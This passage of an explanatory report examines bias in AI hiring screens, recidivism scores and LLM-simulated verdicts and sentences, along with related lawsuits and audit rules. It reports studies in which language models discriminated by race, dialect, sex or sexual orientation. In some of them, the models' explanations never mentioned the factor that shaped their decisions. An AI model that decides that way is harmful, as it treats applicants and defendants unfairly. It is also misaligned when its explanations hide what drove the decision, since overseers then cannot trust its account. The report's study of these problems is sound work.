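In most models, nearly all the errors were refusals to choose. Some of these seem reasonable, since a hiring manager might call two people equal if they differ in one preferred skill. When Llama 3.1 8B erred, it usually chose the weaker candidate, which is worse. A product that has to rank everyone can't refuse to choose, so its results could differ from those in the table. Accuracy was also about 9 points lower on average on real, anonymised résumés.

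The study also compared equally qualified candidates who differed in race or gender. When forced to choose, most models picked White men least often, although GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups. Claude Sonnet 4 was the most accurate model but still showed clear differences. But when one candidate was better qualified, the models' errors favoured each group about equally often. Demographic preferences therefore seem to act mainly as a tie-breaker, which matters a lot when hundreds of similar applicants score close to the cut-off.

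Validity also matters legally. An employer can defend a tool that passes fewer members of one group if the tool measures something the job needs, but this defence fails if the tool can't identify the better candidate.

### Recruiters tend to follow biased advice

Employers often rely on human review to catch a tool's mistakes. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. Their experiment, presented at the 2025 AIES conference on AI and ethics, tested whether reviewers correct biased recommendations.

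The 528 participants, recruited online in the United States, each screened applicants for four jobs. For each job, they saw five résumés, all from men, and had four minutes to pick three people. Two candidates were White and two were from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic), all with similar qualifications. The fifth was plainly unqualified, and the researchers excluded any round in which a participant chose him. Picking three of the four qualified candidates meant choosing more people from one group than the other.

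Participants had no AI advice in the first round. The other three rounds had simulated recommendations, one balanced, one moderately biased and one severely biased. The moderate bias either matched the rates from the embedder test or reversed them. The table shows how often the AI and the participants favoured White candidates.

| Recommendations | AI, well-paid jobs | People, well-paid jobs | AI, low-paid jobs | People, low-paid jobs |
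|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderately favour White candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Moderately favour the other group | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Always favour White candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Always favour the other group | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

People followed moderately biased advice almost exactly, whichever group it favoured, and resisted severely biased advice only a little. Even those who called the recommendations poor followed them. When the AI always favoured non-White candidates for well-paid jobs, the participants who called its recommendations poor were about 45 points less likely to favour White candidates than without advice.

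The experiment probably overstates how closely recruiters follow a tool. The qualified candidates were about equally good, so participants could follow the advice without choosing a worse one, and most participants had little or no hiring experience. But experience made no detectable difference, and applicants who have passed a cut-off are often about equally qualified.

To study bias training, the experiment had some participants take an implicit association test before screening candidates and others take it afterwards. The test measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status, and some workplace training uses similar tests. Taking it first raised the selection of candidates who didn't fit the stereotype for the job by about 13%. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons was. The test shifted choices between well-paid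 and low-paid jobs, but Wilson and colleagues report no significant sign that it made people less likely to follow the AI. These results support a narrower claim than their suggestion that such training could reduce the spread of AI bias.

A more promising change is to have recruiters make a provisional choice before they see the scores, since participants without advice treated the groups about equally. Recruiters should also read a random sample of rejected résumés, because they can't correct the ranker's mistakes if they see only the people it passed.

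### What an outsider can learn about a closed tool

A researcher can send paired applications to an employer and count the callbacks, as labour economists do, but the result combines the effects of the ranker, the language model and the recruiter. To separate these effects, the researcher needs the scores and the rejected applications, which normally only the vendor and employer have.

Even a lawsuit may not produce a vendor's bias tests or its customers' applicant data. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a discrimination case against the maker of a widely used recruiting platform, the plaintiffs requested both, and a magistrate judge refused on 29 May 2026 (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*). Attorney-client privilege protected the tests because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice.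 The applicant data belonged to the customers under their contracts. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) warns that employers may have to produce such data under subpoena, and advises them to negotiate access to their scoring data and the vendor's test results before signing a contract.

The order did require Workday to hand over its own workforce records, because the company uses the same tools to hire. But the order gives vendors a reason to run their bias tests through lawyers, which would leave the public knowing less.

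Under New York City's Local Law 144, employers that use an automated tool to substantially assist hiring decisions must have an independent auditor examine it every year and must publish a summary of the audit. The auditor calculates the selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two, then divides each rate by the highest group's rate. For tools that produce scores, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

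The median is a poor choice for selective jobs. In the invented example above, the audit would report a ratio of 0.85 even if the employer interviewed only the top 1% and the ratio among those interviewed was 0.59. The required audit also leaves out age and disability, and doesn't test whether the tool picks better candidates. Small differences can also be hard to establish with such ratios. In the study that Knowledge at Wharton describes, the ratios were too imprecise to support strong conclusions, so the researchers used paired résumés instead. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that fines under the law can reach $1,500 per violation per day, but a state audit in December 2025 criticised the city's enforcement.

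### The Workday case

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023 after more than 100 rejections from companies that used its software. Columbus' BIN 1230 reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) that some rejections came within hours and that the plaintiffs argue Morehouse College on Mobley's résumé could have signalled his race. Karvonen and Marks also used Morehouse, among other colleges, as a proxy for race in their experiments. The plaintiffs allege that Workday trains its AI on employers' existing workforces and so reproduces their biases, which Workday denies.

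The court rejected the claim that Workday meant to discriminate, but allowed claims of disparate impact. In 2024 it also held that Workday wasn't an employment agency but could be liable as an employer's "agent", because customers had plausibly delegated to it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) summarises the reasoning.

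On 22 June 2026, Judge Rita Lin went further, holding that under California law a vendor's liability doesn't depend on its customers' liability. Workday can be directly liable for its "own engagement" in regulated hiring activities, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. This can apply even when the applicant and the job are in other states, because Workday allegedly runs the tools from California. Lin also allowed a claim that the software can screen out people with disabilities through proxies such as gaps in employment. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) quotes Workday's reply that its technology looks only at job qualifications and makes no hiring decisions. The court has so far decided only which claims may proceed, not whether the tools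 discriminate.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argued in its filings of 10 November 2026 that responsibility lies with employers, who decide whether to switch on each feature, how to configure it and whom to reject. Workday added that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not.

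This comparison is a weak version of the replacement test. According to figures the plaintiffs cite, employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made about 27 million offers, or roughly one for every 13 applications. Most applicants would therefore report rejection or silence with or without the AI features. A better test would compare the ratio between groups' success rates at the two sets of employers, but that requires the data that the plaintiffs couldn't get from Workday. A hearing on whether the case can continue as a group action is set for 9 March 2027.

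The two sides' accounts point to different sources of bias. Training on existing workforces would put it in the weights, which the vendor controls, while a customer's configuration is closer to a deployer's system prompt. Both accounts could be true, and the rulings don't require choosing between them. A vendor can be liable for its own part while the employer remains liable for the decision. A Connecticut law in force since October 2026 bars employers, according to Mills, from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

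### Which source each duty reaches

The European Union's AI Act classifies systems that evaluate job candidates as high-risk and imposes duties on their developers and deployers. Under the version adopted in 2024, these duties were to apply to hiring systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, so the start date may have changed.

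| Duty | Who bears it | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Check training data for bias (AI Act) | Developer | Weights |
| Use relevant, representative input data (AI Act) | Deployer, for data it controls | The case file, and arguably retrieved documents and accumulated context |
| Provide human oversight (AI Act) | Developer and deployer | The final decision, but none of the four sources |
| Yearly bias audit (Local Law 144) | Employer | The combined effect of all sources, without separating them |
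| Liability as an employer's agent (*Mobley*) | Vendor | Whatever the vendor's own tool contributes |

The AI Act's oversight rules mention people's tendency to rely too much on a system's output, but Wilson and colleagues' results suggest that making reviewers aware of this tendency won't be enough.

None of these duties directly covers the system prompt, which an employer can change in minutes. Under Local Law 144, an employer could add a company description or selectivity rule, like those that produced gaps in Karvonen and Marks's tests, and use it for months before the next yearly audit.

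## Sentencing and recidivism tools: bias in labels and thresholds

Criminal courts used software to assess defendants before large language models existed. A conventional risk assessment tool is a formula, fitted to past cases, that turns facts such as a defendant's age and prior record into a risk score. It has no system prompt, retrieved documents or accumulated context, so any bias in the score must come from the formula's weights or the case file. The weights depend on the label, the outcome the developer trained the formula to predict. The score's effect on defendants depends on the threshold above which a court treats someone as high-risk.

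### Predicting arrests instead of crimes

A judge setting bail wants to know whether the defendant will commit another crime. The records show only whether police arrested the defendant again, so developers often use rearrest as the label. The tool for bail decisions in *Triage Score* (2026), for example, predicts rearrest after release.

Arrests are a poor record of crime. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Police may also catch a larger share of offenders in one group than in another, which would distort comparisons between the groups. Suppose they catch 75% of reoffenders in group A, whose neighbourhoods they patrol heavily, and 50% in group B. Police rearrest 45% of the people a tool flags as high-risk in each group, so the tool looks equally accurate for both.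 But if every arrest was justified, 60% of the flagged people in group A reoffended (0.45 / 0.75) and 90% of those in group B (0.45 / 0.5). People in group B therefore had to be much more likely to reoffend before the tool flagged them. An auditor who checked the scores against arrest records would miss this difference, because the records leave out a larger share of group B's reoffenders.

Past detention decisions also leave outcomes missing from the data. *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (2025) analyses New York City bail records, where misconduct means missing a court hearing or getting arrested for a new crime. A defendant in jail can do neither, so the records can't reveal whether judges detained many Black defendants who would have done neither if released.

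### The COMPAS dispute

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation of COMPAS, a commercial risk score developed by Northpointe. The investigation used records of people scored in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and ProPublica counted anything above 4 as high-risk. Among defendants with no new arrest within two years, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to have a high-risk score. Among those with a new arrest, Black defendants were about half as likely as White defendants to have a low-risk score. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants.

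Northpointe replied that similar shares of Black and White defendants with high-risk scores reoffended, so a high-risk score meant the same thing for both groups. Other critics of ProPublica found that people with the same score were about equally likely to reoffend, whatever their race.

Chouldechova reanalysed the records of 3,696 Black and 2,454 White defendants and found that both sides' factual claims were correct. Her figures imply that about 45% of the Black defendants who didn't reoffend had high-risk scores, compared with 23% of the White defendants who didn't. The odds of a wrong high-risk score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for White defendants, and still 1.7 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, prior record and the seriousness of the charge.

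### Why both sides could be right

Chouldechova showed that the two findings are linked by four quantities, measured separately for each group:

- p, the base rate, is the share of the group that reoffends (in practice, the share with a new arrest).
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people flagged as high-risk who reoffend. Northpointe's test was whether PPV is equal across groups.
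- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool didn't flag.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom it did flag. ProPublica's test was whether the two error rates are equal across groups.

In a group of N people, Np reoffend, and the tool correctly flags Np(1 − FNR) of them. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV) / PPV wrong ones. Multiplying these gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the N(1 − p) people who don't reoffend gives

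FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a tool has a positive predictive value of 0.7 and a false negative rate of 0.3 in each of two groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of 0.5 and 0.3.

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged | 350 | 210 |
| Wrongly flagged | 150 | 90 |
| Don't reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 0.30 | 0.13 |

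The tool's flags are equally reliable in both groups, and it misses the same share of reoffenders in each. But people in the first group who won't reoffend are more than twice as likely to get a high-risk score as those in the second. In the Broward County data, the base rates of reoffending were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants, so a tool that passed Northpointe's test could not also pass ProPublica's.

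No purely technical fix can therefore satisfy everyone. While base rates differ, retraining, better data, deleting race from the file or editing a model's activations can't equalise PPV and both error rates unless the tool never wrongly flags anyone. The formula holds however the tool makes its predictions, so it applies to language models too.

It doesn't show that COMPAS was fair, or that the whole difference in false positive rates was unavoidable. At ProPublica's threshold, the PPV for White defendants was 0.591, which implies that COMPAS missed about 47% of White reoffenders. With the same PPV and miss rate, the false positive rate for Black defendants would have been about 38% instead of 45%, still far above the 23% for White defendants.

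### Changing the threshold or the label

Some critics thought ProPublica's threshold of 4 was too low and suggested 7. A higher threshold flags fewer people in both groups, which reduces mistaken flags but misses more reoffenders. Chouldechova found that the groups' error rates were still clearly unequal at 7.

If a court equalised false positive rates while keeping positive predictive value (PPV) equal, Chouldechova estimates that the tool would have to miss around 70% of Black reoffenders. She thinks it may be better, at least in some cases, to let PPV differ a little, for example by setting a separate threshold for each race. Separate thresholds could balance both error rates, but they would fail a paired audit and invite a claim of disparate treatment.

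The court can also change what a high score leads to. A false positive does serious harm to a defendant who gets a longer sentence because of it, but it does much less harm, and may even help, if the result is an offer of drug treatment or supervision.

Changing the label addresses the policing problem more directly. Predicting only arrests for violent crime would exclude many of the minor offences that police solve least often, though more than half of violent crimes would still be missing from the arrest data. Predicting missed hearings separately from new arrests would also help, because someone who forgets a court date needs a different response from someone likely to hurt another person. If the new label brings the groups' base rates closer together, the fairness measures will also conflict less, so developers should publish base rates by group for each label they considered.

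These changes matter little if judges ignore the score. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) cites a large randomised trial in which giving judges risk scores had little effect on detention. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* (2024) describes a study in which racial disparities persisted partly because judges declined some of the alternatives to jail that the tool recommended.

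### Dialect and hypothetical verdicts

A language model can read a defendant's own words, which a conventional score does not use. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested whether dialect affects language models' decisions. They gave 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, tweets in African American English or Standardized American English, without mentioning race in any prompt. One set had 2,019 pairs of tweets with the same meaning, such as "they be feelin too real" and "they feel too real". Another set used unrelated tweets in each dialect, which is more realistic but lets the subject matter differ as well.

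In one hypothetical trial, the charge was unspecified and the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant. The models convicted 68.7% of the time when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. In a second trial, the defendant had committed first-degree murder, and the models chose death over life imprisonment 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for standard English. Tests with Appalachian English and with misspelt text suggested that a general bias against non-standard writing couldn't fully explain the models' stereotypes about speakers of African American English.

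These trials gave the models no relevant evidence, so the gaps may be larger than they would be with real evidence. Most of the models were already old in 2024, and only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had received post-training with human feedback.

When Hofmann and colleagues asked directly about African Americans, GPT-3.5, which was trained with human feedback, gave much more favourable descriptions than its predecessor GPT-3, which wasn't. The stereotypes triggered by dialect didn't differ significantly between the two models. Hofmann and colleagues write at one point that human feedback strengthens this hidden prejudice, but the comparison doesn't support that. Larger models did show more of the hidden prejudice than smaller ones.

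The bias probably enters the weights during both pretraining and post-training. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research in which African American Language made up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets. It also cites evidence that reward models, which score a model's answers during post-training, often score the dialect lower. Hofmann and colleagues add that common feedback datasets have no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally.

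Newer models are still biased against writers of African American English. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 models from nine organisations, and all of them rated these writers as less educated and less hireable. The difference in hireability was significant in 14 models. Sixteen models also rated the writers as less intelligent, but this gap was much smaller.

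Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three models rate the same 2,019 pairs of tweets on 12 traits, such as intelligence and aggression. The bias grew when a model compared the two tweets directly, and naming the dialects made it worse. Fine-tuning a model to give both versions the same score reduced the bias on some traits when it rated tweets one at a time, but the improvement often disappeared in direct comparisons. A sentencing judge normally considers one defendant at a time, which is closer to the separate ratings. Neither of these newer studies tested verdicts, so they don't show whether current models would convict speakers of the dialect more often.

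### Language models as judges and jurors

Other researchers state the defendant's characteristics openly. In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) took 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments, changed one detail at a time, such as the defendant's sex or wealth, and asked models for a prison term. Of the 15 models they ran on the least random setting, 14 showed significant effects for more of these details than chance would explain. Where sex mattered, women generally got shorter sentences, and where household registration mattered, people registered in rural areas got longer ones. Earlier research had found similar patterns in human decisions. Newer and larger models were no fairer than older and smaller ones.

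Hu and colleagues also report that more accurate models were more biased. They measured accuracy as closeness to the sentences that human judges had imposed, so a model that copied the judges' biases would count as more accurate. This is the same label problem, with past sentences in place of arrests. Their bias measure also counts statistically significant effects, which are easier to detect in models whose answers vary less at random. None of the models predicted real sentences well, since their average error was more than five years.

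Language models can also learn statistics that reflect policing. In one example in *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models* (2025), a model that had not been trained on the court's records predicted whether a defendant would reoffend. Its output included the claim that young African-American men had been "statistically associated with higher reoffending rates".

Models can be biased against groups one might not expect. In *LLMs as Jurors*, Sun, Zappalà and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet a sexual assault case previously used with human mock jurors. The odds of a guilty verdict were 1.58 times as high for White defendants as for Black defendants, and the human jurors had leaned the same way. This was partly because the models rated White defendants as more typical sex offenders, so the result might reverse for another crime. The evidence had a much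 larger effect than race, with five accusers instead of one raising the odds about 18-fold.

In *Is Artificial Intelligence Fair for All?*, six models recommended longer sentences for heterosexual defendants than for LGBTQ defendants. Adding general legal principles to the prompt reduced the difference but didn't remove it. None of the models' explanations mentioned sexual orientation, much as the hiring models' explanations in Karvonen and Marks's tests never mentioned race.

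A system prompt can also change a verdict. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) had 20 recent models act as jurors in 500 invented criminal cases, with each juror's background and politics in the system prompt. The simulated jurors were generally harsher on defendants whose backgrounds were opposed to their own, and their politics strongly affected how serious a crime they found the defendant guilty of. These results partly reflect the instructions, since the prompts asked the models to play these people.

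Some results favour the models. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) report that GPT-4o applied precedent correctly and ignored an irrelevant appeal to sympathy in a simulated war crimes case, whereas 31 US federal judges in the original experiment had let sympathy influence them. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers*, models' sentences in two fictional cases varied less than those of 123 retired judges. Consistency is valuable, but a consistent model can still treat groups unequally, for example by adding exactly one year to every sentence for members of one group.

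None of these experiments determined the outcome of a real case, and there is little public evidence that courts let language models choose verdicts or sentences. Wu reports that some lawyers have begun rehearsing trials before simulated juries. In the best-documented use in real criminal cases, California prosecutors use a language model to keep certain information out of their own view.

### Race-blind charging

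A California law passed in 2022 requires prosecutors to make an initial charging decision from a police report with race, names and skin colour removed. In *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) evaluated bc2, a tool they developed to redact these reports using GPT-4.1. Prosecutors used it on at least 119,030 cases in 2025. Of the state's 58 counties, 29 reported using bc2, 17 used something else, five said they weren't complying and seven didn't reply.

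bc2 missed at least one legally required redaction in 3.3% of 1,067 police reports from across the country. OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a general-purpose tool, was a poor substitute, missing at least one name in 66.6% of the reports. Testing also improved bc2. An earlier version overlooked police abbreviations such as "B/M", which gives a person's race and sex.

Removing every required item still leaves clues to a person's race. To measure them, Walia and colleagues had a language model rate the racial signals in 1,445 reports and used the ratings to predict whether the arrested person was White. The table shows how often the prediction would rate a White person as more likely to be White than a non-White person arrested in the same county. Random guessing would score 0.5.

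| Information available | Score |
|---|---|
| Full report | 0.82 |
| Without what the law says to remove | 0.70 |
| Also without locations, hair and eye colour | 0.63 |
| Only the alleged offence, county and basic features of the text | 0.53 |

The law therefore leaves a good deal of racial information in the report, and the extra redactions in bc2 remove about 43% of what could still be removed. These figures assume perfect redaction, and an experienced prosecutor might guess race better or worse than the software. The researchers keep quotations in African-American Vernacular English because changing a witness's words could distort the evidence. That is reasonable when a person makes the decision, but if an office ever gave the decision to a language model, the quotations would still contain the dialect that Hofmann and colleagues found models respond to.

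It isn't yet clear whether race-blind charging changes who gets charged. Earlier evidence of racial bias in charging is mixed, and Walia and colleagues have finished a randomised trial but not yet reported its results. Redaction also happens after the arrest, so it can't correct bias there. *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (2020) points out that discrimination in the arrest may be impossible to detect from the incident report.

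### Statistical evidence after sentencing

California also lets defendants challenge the outcome. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the US Supreme Court required proof of intentional discrimination in the defendant's own case, so statistics about the whole system were not enough. *Can LLMs Synthesize Court-Ready Statistical Evidence?* (Komarla, 2026) explains that the state's Racial Justice Act of 2020 rejects that approach and lets a defendant use statistics to show that prosecutors in the county sought more severe charges, or courts imposed more severe sentences, than in similar cases involving people of other races. Because the defendant doesn't have to prove intent, these statistics could in principle expose a disparity that came from a risk score or a language model.

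Suppose that 60 of 200 non-White defendants convicted of robbery received an extra term for using a gun, compared with 40 of 200 White defendants. The non-White defendants were 1.5 times as likely to receive the extra term (30% against 20%). The chi-square statistic is 5.33, above the 3.84 cut-off that McNemar's test also uses.

Few defendants have got that far. They first have to show a substantial likelihood of a violation, then obtain the prosecutors' data, and then prove the claim at a hearing. Komarla cites a state committee that found only three cases in which a trial court had ruled on the merits of a statistical claim after a hearing. The courts denied two of the claims, rejecting the expert's methods and faulting the defence for not giving examples of people charged differently for similar conduct.

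Komarla founded Redo.io, a free service that runs these tests on 95,000 prison records and has a language model write up the results. It could help defendants who can't afford a statistician. It also lets lawyers quickly try different definitions of a "similar" case, and anyone who tries enough of them will find a significant result by chance. A court should therefore ask how many comparisons the lawyer ran.

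The Act doesn't specify which differences between defendants to adjust for, and the choice can decide the case. Prior convictions are an obvious candidate because judges may legitimately give repeat offenders longer sentences. But if police stopped one group more often, its members will have longer records for the same behaviour, and adjusting for those records will hide part of the disparity.
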